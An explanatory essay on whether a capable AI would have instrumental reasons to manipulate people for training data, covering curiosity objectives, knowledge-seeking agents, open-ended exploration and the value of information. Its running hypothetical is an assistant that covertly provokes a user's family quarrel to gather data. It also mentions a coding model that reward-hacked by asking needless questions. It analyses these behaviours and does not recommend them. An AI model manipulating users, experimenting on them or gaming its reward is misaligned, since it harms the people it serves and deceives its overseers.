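# Whether a capable AI would have instrumental reasons to manipulate people in order to generate training data

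## The argument and the ideas it uses

Some AI systems learn from data that people produce, and some researchers propose systems that would seek out such data themselves. One AI safety question is whether a capable system of this kind would have reason to manipulate people into producing data it could not get by watching them. Manipulation here means influencing people covertly or by bypassing their judgement.

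Suppose a developer periodically retrains a chat assistant on its conversations with many millions of users. The assistant is good at recipes and code but poor at helping people through family quarrels, because few users bring them up. It could wait for more quarrels to come up, or ask users whether they would talk about one. Or, in an ordinary chat about a birthday dinner, it could make a remark that leaves a woman wondering whether her brother meant to leave her out. The developer could then train it on the weeks of conversation that follow. This case is invented, but the assistant resembles the running example in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), an assistant that answers questions in a chat window, shops and hails cabs for its users, and goes out of date unless it keeps finding new data to train on.

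### Training data, and learning that lasts

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that developers set by training. The training procedure runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from some target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. These examples, called training data, can be web pages, solved problems, or records of people using the model.

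A conversation is useful for training when something in it bears on how the model should have answered. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, cut each conversation into triples: the history so far, the model's reply, and the user's next message. In one of their examples a user wants a bare yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a "yes" with a needless clause attached, and complains. Their method runs the model again with the complaint in view and checks how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the original reply now looks. The score of a token is

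log P(token | history, complaint) − log P(token | history),

where both probabilities also take in the part of the reply that came before. A negative score marks a token that the model would have been less likely to write had it known what was coming, and training then makes that token rarer.

They tried this on about 14,000 real conversations. One model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. A smaller model improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on the same test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. So a model can learn from ordinary conversations with users, even when nobody has labelled or rated them.

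The method depends on an ability that models have before any of this training. When a user complains, the model can usually correct itself in its next reply, with its parameters exactly as they were. That improvement does not last. As *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, the model loses it once the feedback is no longer in its context, the text it has in front of it. Training is what carries the lesson over to conversations with other people. (Products that keep written notes about a user fall somewhere in between.)

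In the birthday dinner case, an assistant that aims only to help the woman with this quarrel needs only what it learns from her during the chat. An assistant has a reason to make her produce training data only if someone later trains on the conversation and the assistant's goals extend to what the retrained model will be able to do.

Developers vary a lot in how much they retrain models on user interactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard what users reveal in conversation. Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on real use and receives feedback on most suggested edits within an hour. According to a summary of its post on daily.dev, Cursor releases a newly trained version every five hours.

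Learning from users, even in a five-hour loop, is different from seeking data from them. A data-seeking system chooses or acts to obtain data because the data would improve its model or abilities. *Software²*, Jiang's 2023 article in The Gradient, describes mainstream training as "not inherently data-seeking" because it aims for quantity and ignores how informative the data are. Jiang and colleagues want to wrap training in an outer loop that seeks data. One part of this loop, "active online collection", picks out conversations that a deployed assistant handled badly, judged for example by whether users engaged with what it offered.

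Selecting from existing conversations does not affect the people who had them. Causing revealing conversations to happen is a further step, which Jiang and colleagues do not take. Their stated safety worry about online collection is that a skewed selection of data will produce biased models. In the main experiment of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model in training could not bring such conversations about, because other models had written the replies in the logs.

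### Ends and means

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a goal the agent already has. For example, people usually buy plane tickets because they want to travel, not because they value the tickets themselves. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an essay from a reference site on AI alignment, uses this example to warn against assuming a separate drive behind every useful act.

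A system can value data as an end or as a means. Its developer may give it a curiosity objective, which rewards it for encountering new or informative data, so that it values data for their own sake. Or it may value data because they help it achieve another goal, as in Arbital's standard example of a machine that only wants to make paperclips. Such a machine would calculate the value of information, which is how many more paperclips it can expect to make if it learns a given fact before acting. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a companion page to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a very capable system would most likely investigate the world because of this calculation, without anything like human curiosity.

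For the people being manipulated, the distinction mostly affects when the system would stop. The paperclip machine has no reason to cause another family quarrel once the expected gain in paperclips no longer justifies the resources needed to cause it. A system with a curiosity objective continues as long as people have something new to show it. In both cases, "wants" describes a pattern in the actions the system selects and doesn't imply any feeling.

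### Five premises

No single text seems to set out the whole argument. The nearest is Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a blog post by Scott Alexander about Elon Musk's proposal to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious". Musk's thought was that such an AI would keep humanity around because people are more interesting than rocks. Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely do well out of it. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might find simulated people cheaper to study than real ones. This is experiment on people for the sake of knowledge. Retraining plays no part in it, and neither does manipulation in particular. The remaining pieces lie scattered through work on exploration, on instrumental goals, on learners that change their own data, and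 on manipulation. Joined up, with the joins a matter of reconstruction, they give:

1. The system wants data that improve it, as an end or as a means.
2. It can gain by changing people's behaviour, beyond what it gains by observing them.
3. People supply data worth having that it cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.
4. Manipulation gets these data better than asking, paying or watching.
5. Nothing in its values, its training or its situation outweighs that reason.

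The argument for premise 1 is based on ordinary planning. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reasons that better observations help an agent make better predictions, which help it get more of whatever its utility function (the score it uses to rank outcomes) rewards. The agent will therefore collect information, even information that other agents consider secret.

An earlier, weaker form of premise 2 appears in research on agents that model one another. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, notes that an agent can act on others just to see how they respond, and so improve its model of them. It warns that such probing may change the others' behaviour in unintended ways, whereas premise 2 treats that change as the source of the gain. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is closer to the premise. It holds that a system which can easily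 influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward often depends on what they do. In that paper, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Training can strengthen such a behaviour without the system planning it, so a system can have an incentive to do something even when it would be a stretch to say it has a *reason* to.

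Alexander's simulated people are an objection to premise 3, because if an AI can learn nearly as much from a model of a person as from the person, it has little reason to manipulate the person. There are also alternatives to premise 4. Hibbard's list of ways an agent can learn more includes adding cameras and improving its existing sensors, neither of which requires deceiving anyone.

Hibbard is more hopeful about premise 5 than in the rest of the chapter, which lists many ways an AI might mislead and control people. He writes that an AI will spy, lie and manipulate "only if those actions increase utility values", and designers could in principle choose a utility function that ranks futures without manipulation higher. Arbital illustrates the same point with an oak tree. If that particular tree is precious to you, you will not cut it down for wood, even though most other people would. Hibbard's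 argument does not establish whether anyone can reliably give an AI system such a preference.

### A reason, and reason enough

The argument could support a weak conclusion or a much stronger one. The weak conclusion is that the system has some reason to manipulate people for data, which other considerations may outweigh. The strong conclusion is that the system has reason overall to manipulate people, given all the drawbacks, constraints and alternatives, and that it would do so.

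The weak conclusion needs premises 1 and 2 but only half of premise 3. People must supply data worth having, even if the same data are easier to get elsewhere. Manipulation must also be one way of changing what people do, which hardly anyone would deny, but it need not work better than asking. The strong conclusion needs all five premises in full. Its last clause also assumes a system competent enough to notice and use the opportunity, which is why the question concerns a *capable* AI.

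A strategy can help an agent reach its goal without being the best one available. Arbital gives the example of somebody who wants to get to San Francisco and could buy a ticket for $20,000. Buying it beats staying at home, so in the weak sense there is a reason to do it, but there is also a ticket for $400. Showing that a strategy helps is therefore not enough; one has to show that no alternative does better. In Arbital's notation, an agent selects the policy with the highest expected utility, so the claim has to be that this policy includes the strategy.

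Invented figures can illustrate the same point about data. Suppose that, measured in units of the system's goal, watching users brings data worth 4, asking them brings 9, and manipulating them brings 10. Watching loses the system nothing and asking loses it 1. Manipulating loses it 3, because some users notice and leave, and because the manipulation produces some of what the others say. The system then nets 4 by watching, 8 by asking and 7 by manipulating, so the weak conclusion is true of it and the strong one is false. If manipulating lost it only 1, it would net 9 that way, and both conclusions would be true.

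General strategies survive this kind of test better than specific ones. Arbital observes that "acquire resources" is hard to improve on, while "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes" probably has a better alternative. Similarly, "get more information" is a safe guess about what a capable system would do, but "get it by manipulating people" seems much closer to the pickaxe example. The weak conclusion is therefore fairly easy to accept. There is more reason for caution about the strong one, which depends on the comparison in premise 4 and the absence of obstacles in premise 5. The strong conclusion may also hold for some systems and not others, since claims of this sort describe what most goals would favour by default, and a particular system may have been built to be an exception.

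### Learning, predictability and approval

The argument concerns AI systems that manipulate people in order to learn from them. Two other motives, making people easier to predict and earning their approval, also come up in writing about AI and manipulation and are easy to mistake for this one.

Predictability is worth something to any system that does better when its forecasts of people come true. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recommender system, the software that chooses what a platform displays, which may have a built-in incentive to make users more predictable so as to keep them engaged. It is close to the reverse of a wish to learn. Hibbard sets out two idealised agents, due to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, that bring this out. The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever its most probable guess about the next observation is right, and 0 otherwise. The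 knowledge-seeking agent scores minus the probability that its model gave to what it has seen, so it does best when events surprise it. (This is a crude measure of learning, since a coin toss would satisfy it as well as a conversation.)

Suppose each agent can ask a user one of two questions. The model assigns 95 per cent probability to one answer to question A and 50 per cent to each of two answers to question B. The prediction-seeker expects 0.95 from A and 0.5 from B, so it asks A. The knowledge-seeker expects −(0.95² + 0.05²) = −0.905 from A and −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.5 from B, so it asks B. If they could change the user beforehand, the prediction-seeker would make the user more predictable and the knowledge-seeker would make the user less so. Hibbard recalls an Othello program he wrote in 1980, which became unbeatable in his department after he had it favour positions with many moves for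 itself and few for its opponent. Its opponents were often left with one or two legal moves. When an opponent has only one legal move, that move is perfectly predictable, so observing it provides no new information.

Approval is the motive most directly linked to how developers train chat assistants. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argue that training a model to maximise users' positive feedback gives it an incentive to manipulate those users who are vulnerable to it. Hibbard's example is an AI that seeks human approval and gives people drugs that make them approve. An AI with this motive seeks good ratings rather than data. A system that aims to learn can gain more from a complaint than from praise. The user who objected to the needless clause about water gave the model something to correct, but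 would have denied an approval-seeking model its reward.

In the birthday dinner case, a system seeking approval would take the woman's side against her brother, while one that sought to make her predictable would settle her into a routine. The assistant that needs to learn about quarrels would prolong this one, and would prefer her to say things it could not have guessed.

Real systems seldom fit this distinction neatly, partly because a thumbs-up can be both a reward and training data. The summary on daily.dev reports that the model Composer learned to put off making edits by asking clarifying questions it did not need answered. The summary classes this as reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises a system's measured reward without doing the job the reward stands for, though from outside it looks like an attempt to gather information. Telling the two apart would require checking whether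 the model keeps asking questions when it can learn nothing from the answers.

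## How curiosity objectives score data about people

How a system with a curiosity objective would act toward people depends on how that objective scores data. The main curiosity objectives differ more than their shared name suggests.

Most curiosity objectives come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. If the only reward is for a task, the agent tends to settle on the first approach that works and never discovers the alternatives. Developers counter this with an intrinsic reward, a bonus for encountering unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues describe two common ways of using it. A single agent can maximise a weighted sum of the task reward and the bonus. Alternatively, one policy (a rule for choosing actions) can collect unfamiliar data while a separate policy learns the task from that data.

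### Novelty and surprise

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before. A common form is

r(s) = 1 / √N(s),

where s is the situation and N(s) is the number of visits so far. The first family quarrel that an assistant comes across earns it 1, and the hundredth earns it 0.1. Counting is awkward in conversation, because hardly any two chats match word for word, so the developer has to decide which ones are similar enough to count together. If the developer groups chats by subject, the assistant will steer towards subjects that users seldom raise. If the grouping is by person, it will prefer strangers to regulars. Whether there is anything to learn makes no difference to the bonus. A user who types with her elbows produces situations that the assistant has never seen.

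Prediction error is a measure of how badly the agent's model did. One version is

r = −log₂ p(o),

where o is what the agent observes and p(o) is the probability that its model gave to o beforehand. The unit is the bit. An observation to which the model gave 50 per cent earns 1 bit, and one to which it gave 1 per cent earns about 6.6. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the reward averages out at the entropy of the observation,

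H = −Σ p log₂ p,

with the sum running over everything that might happen.

Suppose that after each quarrel with her brother, the woman from the birthday dinner case either rings him first or waits for him to ring, and then tells the assistant which she did. If the assistant already knows that she rings first 99 per cent of the time, the entropy of her reply is about 0.08 bits. If it knows that she tosses a fair coin to decide, the entropy is 1 bit. An assistant rewarded for surprise therefore gets about twelve times as much reward when she tosses a coin, and keeps getting it after every quarrel, although in both cases it already knows everything there is to know about how she decides.

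In the noisy TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error can watch television static indefinitely, because it cannot predict the next pattern of dots and is rewarded for each one. Jiang and colleagues call such sources of noise stochastic traps and mention two fixes. One averages the agent's error over a batch of attempts, which removes some of the noise. The other models the unavoidable uncertainty explicitly and subtracts it from the reward.

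People can also produce random noise. An assistant rewarded for surprise would score well by asking users for strings of random digits, which is a nuisance but fairly harmless. It would also gain by making predictable people erratic. If a few remarks could make the woman who nearly always calls first after a quarrel equally likely to call or wait, each later quarrel would yield 1 bit of surprise instead of 0.08, for as long as she stayed that way.

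### Information gain and learning progress

A learner rewarded for information gain keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability, and its reward is the amount by which an observation changes those probabilities. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use the standard measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a simplified notation it is

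gain = Σ w′(ν) log₂ [w′(ν) / w(ν)],

where ν runs over the hypotheses, w(ν) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation and w′(ν) its probability afterwards. Before the observation arrives, the learner can only work out the gain to expect, which comes to

expected gain = H(reply) − average of H(reply | hypothesis).

The last term is the randomness that would remain even if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. Subtracting it removes the score that static would otherwise get.

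The learner is sure of its one hypothesis about the coin-tosser, so the reply's 1 bit of entropy is all randomness that would remain, and the expected gain is 0. The gain is also 0 for the woman who rings first 99 per cent of the time, because 0.08 − 0.08 = 0. Now suppose that the assistant doesn't know her so well. It thinks she is equally likely to be conciliatory, ringing first 90 per cent of the time, or proud, ringing first 10 per cent of the time. The reply is then as uncertain as a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit, but about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain under either hypothesis. The expected gain is the difference, about 0.53 bits. The formula for the change in probabilities gives the same result. If she rings first, the probability that she is conciliatory rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

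The same arithmetic also gives the value of further quarrels.

| What the assistant knows about her | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She rings first 99% of the time | 0.08 | 0 |
| She tosses a fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| She is conciliatory or proud, equally likely | 1 | 0.53 |
| The same, after one quarrel | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| The same, after two quarrels with the same outcome | 0.50 | 0.03 |

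After two quarrels that end the same way, the expected reward from a third is almost zero for an assistant rewarded for information gain. For one rewarded for surprise, it is still half a bit, and about 0.47 bits for every quarrel after that. The claim that a learner does best when people become less predictable therefore holds for surprise, but under information gain, unpredictability earns reward only while the learner can still find out what causes it.

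A learner of this kind would favour whatever best separates its hypotheses about people, which need not be anything dramatic. The quarrels can give the assistant at most 1 bit in total, because it is only trying to learn which of two sorts of person the woman is. If her sister could say for certain, one truthful answer from the sister would provide that whole bit. Even when the assistant has little left to learn from one woman's quarrels, it can still learn from other people's. If it meets millions of users, each of whom might be either sort, it can expect about 0.53 bits from each user's first quarrel.

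Real neural networks do not carry around a list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, so developers have to approximate information gain, for example by training several networks and treating their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Learning progress is easier to compute. It is the fall in the learner's error on some data D as a result of training,

r = L(old parameters, D) − L(new parameters, D),

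where L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who began publishing on artificial curiosity around 1990, has a version called compression progress. It starts from the fact that an outcome to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. The reward is the number of bits that the learner saves on the record of everything it has observed so far, when it replaces its old compressor with an improved one.

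Suppose the record contains 100 of the woman's quarrels, and that she rang first after 90 of them. Before it has learned anything about her habits, a learner needs 100 bits to store the outcomes. Once it has learned the 90 per cent pattern, it needs about 47, so it earns a reward of about 53 bits (ignoring the few needed to store the pattern itself). If she had decided by tossing a coin each time, the record would still take 100 bits after learning, and the learner would earn nothing.

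A learner rewarded in this way would spend its time on whatever aspect of people it is getting better at fastest. It would neglect what it has mastered and anything still too hard for training to help. A novice at human relationships might therefore find family quarrels as unrewarding as static, and take them up only after it had made progress on something simpler. However, a network that forgets what it knew about quarrels can be rewarded for learning it again, and neural networks do forget old material when they train on new material. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem as long as the learner keeps its probabilities.

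### Agents that seek only knowledge

In most of these schemes, curiosity supplements a task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent whose only aim is to explore its world. Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, and AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner built on that method. None of the three could run on a real computer, but they are useful for showing what an objective implies when the agent pursuing it is as capable as theory allows.

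Hibbard's knowledge-seeker is a version of this agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states its objective in the form used for prediction error: the value of a policy to this "entropy-seeking" agent is the expectation of −log ξ, where ξ is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. In a deterministic world, where each action has one fixed result, surprise and information gain are the same quantity, because no randomness remains under any hypothesis and the subtracted term in the expected gain is zero. The two differ when outcomes are partly random. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from telling apart the environments it might be in.

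Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. They show that the resulting agent, KL-KSA (Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent), does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. As he was finishing this work, Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his earlier agent might stare at a detuned television forever. He expected the new one to leave a source of information after a while, explore elsewhere and return later.

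Some reward-driven agents, given control of their inputs, will feed themselves reward. Orseau argued in the interview that a knowledge-seeking agent would not do this, because "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent already knows about anything it plants there, so finding it again teaches it nothing. He added that the agent would assign no value to a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, even though its predictions there would be perfect.

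Orseau uses "manipulating" to mean tampering of any kind. His argument rules out some manipulation of people, because a knowledge-seeker gains nothing by coaching users to repeat its own phrases or frightening them into uniform, predictable politeness. But the argument does not cover remarks whose effects the agent cannot foresee. When the assistant leaves the woman wondering about her brother, it knows what it said but not what she will do, so her reaction gives it new information about her. An agent that cannot fool itself with data it planted therefore still has a use for reactions it provokes, and would generally prefer to provoke ones it could not have predicted.

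### Searching for training data

An idealised knowledge-seeker has no particular interest in human affairs and might spend all its time studying prime numbers. Generalised exploration, proposed by Jiang and colleagues, is much closer to the systems that companies train. Its outer loop searches for tasks or data sets that would most improve the current model, which requires a way to score each candidate.

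The main term in Jiang and colleagues' objective is learning potential, which is related to learning progress. For a task to have high learning potential, the model must not already fully succeed at it, must be able to improve at it efficiently, and must be able to learn its solution without conflicting with the solutions to other tasks. For example, sums in base 8 would conflict with sums in base 10 if the model expected base 10 and couldn't tell the two apart.

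A search guided by learning potential alone could fix on one corner of the space of tasks, or wander into tasks that nobody cares about. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for diversity and a penalty for distance from a set of seed tasks that the designers have picked out. They call this penalty grounding. In outline, the search looks for the task m with the highest

learning potential(m) + α × (distance from recent finds) − β × (distance from seed tasks),

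where α and β are weights that set how much each term matters. People can change the seed tasks and the weights as the search goes on.

A grounding penalty keeps the search relevant to the tasks that designers care about. Those tasks mostly involve people, so the penalty can also turn the search towards data about people. Suppose the search scores each source by adding its learning potential to a diversity bonus and subtracting the grounding penalty. Recipes have a potential of 1, a bonus of 1 and no penalty. Puzzles in an invented alphabet have a potential of 7, a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 6, because nobody needs them. Conversations about family quarrels have a potential of 6, a bonus of 3 and a penalty of 1. Without the penalty, the puzzles score highest with 12, against 9 for the quarrels and 2 for the recipes. With the penalty, the puzzles fall to 6 and the quarrels score highest with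 8.

Grounding does not limit how the system obtains the data. The term compares the content of a task with the content of the seeds, and a transcript of a quarrel that the assistant caused could be as close to "help with family quarrels" as a transcript of one that arose by itself. Designers could presumably choose a distance that penalises provoked conversations, since Jiang and colleagues allow it to depend on particular attributes, such as whether a simulated world obeys the laws of physics, but somebody would have to be able to recognise those conversations. Jiang and colleagues also warn that tight grounding can exclude odd-looking tasks that would have served as stepping stones to useful ones, so developers who want a more capable model have some reason to loosen it.

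In their worked example, a deployed virtual assistant picks out badly handled conversations and also looks for types of request, or websites, on which it often fails. Developers then commission data in those areas. Crowdworkers can supply it, web crawlers can collect dialogue or video demonstrations, and a person can take over when the assistant's predictions become very uncertain, which records how a person handled the case. A generative model trained on all this produces further variations. In his article for The Gradient, Jiang gives the assistant a web browser, which lets it communicate with people through chat interfaces. He also describes the hundreds of millions of users of deployed systems as an effectively endless source of training data.

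This design does not require deceiving anyone, and most of the channels involve paying, asking or watching people. Jiang and colleagues list "How do we safely perform online collection?" among their open questions, but their discussion focuses on the risk of biased models and does not mention manipulation. They know of ways to correct for bias in simpler settings, but they see no principled way to predict its effects when a system collects data for many tasks at once and the tasks interfere with one another.

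### Learning without an end point

Information gain runs out when there is nothing left to learn, and a developer who wants a system to keep improving needs a source that does not run out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition of such a source. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, proofs or strategies for a game. An observer tries to predict the artifacts, and ℓ(t, T) is the error that it makes in predicting artifact T from the first t of them. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

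- Novelty: for any fixed t and any T > t, some later artifact T′ has a higher expected error, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: a longer history always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Television static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, so no pattern is harder to predict than the rest. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of static, it fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something meets both conditions also depends on the observer. Aircraft designs are new to a mouse, but it can't learn from them. A sufficiently advanced alien could understand the designs but would find nothing new in them.

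By this definition, most artificial worlds eventually stop being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. New abilities began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. They suggest the internet as a richer environment. People are probably a large part of what makes it richer, because they keep doing things that an observer would not have predicted from last year's data but can understand more easily with this year's. For an AI observer, humanity might well count as open-ended. But the definition requires that the observer cannot intervene in the system it watches. An assistant that talks to the people it learns from can intervene, so the definition doesn't distinguish the new behavior it would find from the new behavior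 it would cause.

Language models are already used in such loops. Hughes and colleagues cite Voyager, a Minecraft agent in which a language model sets its own sequence of tasks and saves verified skills in a library, without any change to the model's parameters. Other projects use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough to train on. Because the model was trained on so much human writing, it can stand in for a human observer and steer exploration towards what people would find new and worth learning. Like grounding, this biases curiosity towards human concerns.

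Hughes and colleagues treat safety as part of the design problem and call their safety requirements minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building. They worry that people will fail to understand what such a system produces, that it will be hard to steer because it is unpredictable by design, that society will adapt too slowly, and that parts that are safe separately will misbehave when combined. They also regard open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration that becomes more dangerous when the system acts in the real world and keeps learning there. For this danger, they look to existing research on safe exploration and on penalties for side effects. They don't single out acting on people to learn from them, though a penalty for side effects might catch some cases if it counted changes to people's lives.

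### Exploring everything

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can undo every mistake. In the real world, some mistakes are permanent. For example, an apology doesn't always restore a friendship. In research on safe exploration, Cohen and colleagues proved a discouraging theorem about what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly under these conditions.

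Thoroughness here means asymptotic optimality, which can be strong or weak. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between its expected future reward and the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from that point shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. This standard is modest because it counts only future reward, so an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as any policy could from there.

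The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, that the agent never approaches a state of permanent near-maximal reward. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible means, roughly, that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about E with more than a negligible chance. For weakly optimal agents, the slightly weaker result is that either E happens or opportunities for it stop coming up regularly. When E is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for being so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

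The proof depends on a lemma called "Try Everything". After an agent has tried some course of action ten times with poor results, there is still a computable environment that matches everything it has seen and in which an eleventh attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't ignore this one, so it can't give up the action for good. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing E, the probability that E has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, that is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts.

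E can also be something that happens to other people, such as an assistant's experiments breaking up a family. An assistant that satisfied the theorem's conditions and kept getting chances to cause this would eventually do so, whatever it had learned from earlier attempts. The mere possibility of an unlimited reward would be enough, even if the assistant had no malice and little expectation of success.

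How much this matters depends on whether anyone would build such an agent. One of the theorem's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was not asymptotically optimal, because he never tested it. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal either, because it weighs each experiment by its expected return and may decide that no further experiment is worth it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent (one that maximises expected reward given its current probabilities) that can always take a reward of ½, or try an alternative that gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, if that moment ever comes. At the start, one try raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try at step 100 still brings nothing, another is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. A capable system that values data only as a means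 would presumably behave more like this agent.

Choosing the right curiosity objective is not enough to make a thorough explorer safe. Cohen and colleagues review three agents known to be asymptotically optimal, and two of them, BayesExp and Inq, use information gain to explore. These two explore less and less often, because there is only a finite amount for them to learn, but they never stop. BayesExp, for example, explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, and that threshold also keeps falling. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum thread about the theorem, one participant concludes that even weak optimality is too much to ask and wonders what lesser guarantee would still be useful.

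As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The mentor may be human and need not be an expert. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot, and it learns from what the mentor does and what follows. In the long run, its reward at least matches what the mentor would get, provided that it doesn't look ever further ahead as it ages. The probability that it hands over control falls to zero over time. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

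The mentor chooses the actions rather than approving or vetoing the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues prefer this in complex environments because a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions is dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Manipulation seems to be an example. A supervisor reading the chat about the birthday dinner could easily overlook the remark about the brother, but a decent person writing in the assistant's place would be unlikely to make it.

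Mentee's restraint applies only to exploration. Otherwise, it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. If its reward depended on having good data, and it had come to believe from watching people that a hurtful remark makes them talk, its design would not stop it from making one.

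## Whether a capable AI would want training data at all

A system with a curiosity objective seeks data because its developers reward it for doing so. Most systems have some other purpose, such as answering questions or winning games, so premise 1 holds for them only if data would help with that purpose.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that information would help with almost any purpose. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Chess books and tutors would improve its play, so it wants money to pay for them. He expects systems in general to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He lists manipulation as a way to take resources from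 others, but not as a way to get information.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise expects agents with many different final goals to value many kinds of information, because it tends to improve their decisions. Learning that lasts should be worth more to them than a single fact. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that a system that improves its rate of learning will perform better from then on. Training on many family quarrels could help an assistant with every family it meets later, while a fact about one brother helps it with only one.

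### What information is worth

Suppose the woman from the birthday dinner case asks the assistant whether she should ring her brother or give him time, and each option is equally likely to be right. The assistant's goal is to give good advice, and it values right advice at 100 and wrong advice at 0. Without more information, the expected value is 50 whichever option it recommends.

Now suppose she shows the assistant her brother's last text message, and it can tell his mood from such messages 80 per cent of the time. It can then expect 80, so the message is worth 80 − 50 = 30. If training had raised its accuracy to 90 per cent, it could expect 90, and the message would be worth 40. The training is therefore worth 10 each time a question like this comes up.

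The next table breaks down the figures for the less accurate assistant. Each entry is the percentage chance that the message points a certain way and the advice turns out right.

| What the message suggests | Recommend ringing | Recommend waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He wants to hear from her | 40 | 10 |
| He wants to be left alone | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Without the message, the assistant has to choose a whole column and gets 50, but the message lets it choose the larger entry in each row and get 40 + 40 = 80.

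The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never lower an agent's expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. Let g(k, j) be the entry for signal k and act j, as in the table. The agent can expect

max over j of Σₖ g(k, j)

if it chooses now, and

Σₖ (max over j of g(k, j))

if it looks first. The second can't be smaller than the first, because an agent that has seen the signal can still do what it would have done anyway. It is larger whenever no single act is best for every signal that might come. Good was not quite the first to see this. Frank Ramsey had sketched the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

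Information that couldn't change any decision is worth nothing. Suppose the assistant is already 90 per cent sure that the brother wants to hear from his sister, and it reads messages correctly 80 per cent of the time. Even after a cold message, the odds are still 18 to 8 that he wants to hear from her, so the assistant would advise her to ring either way. A learner rewarded for information gain would still expect a reward of about 0.10 bits for reading the message.

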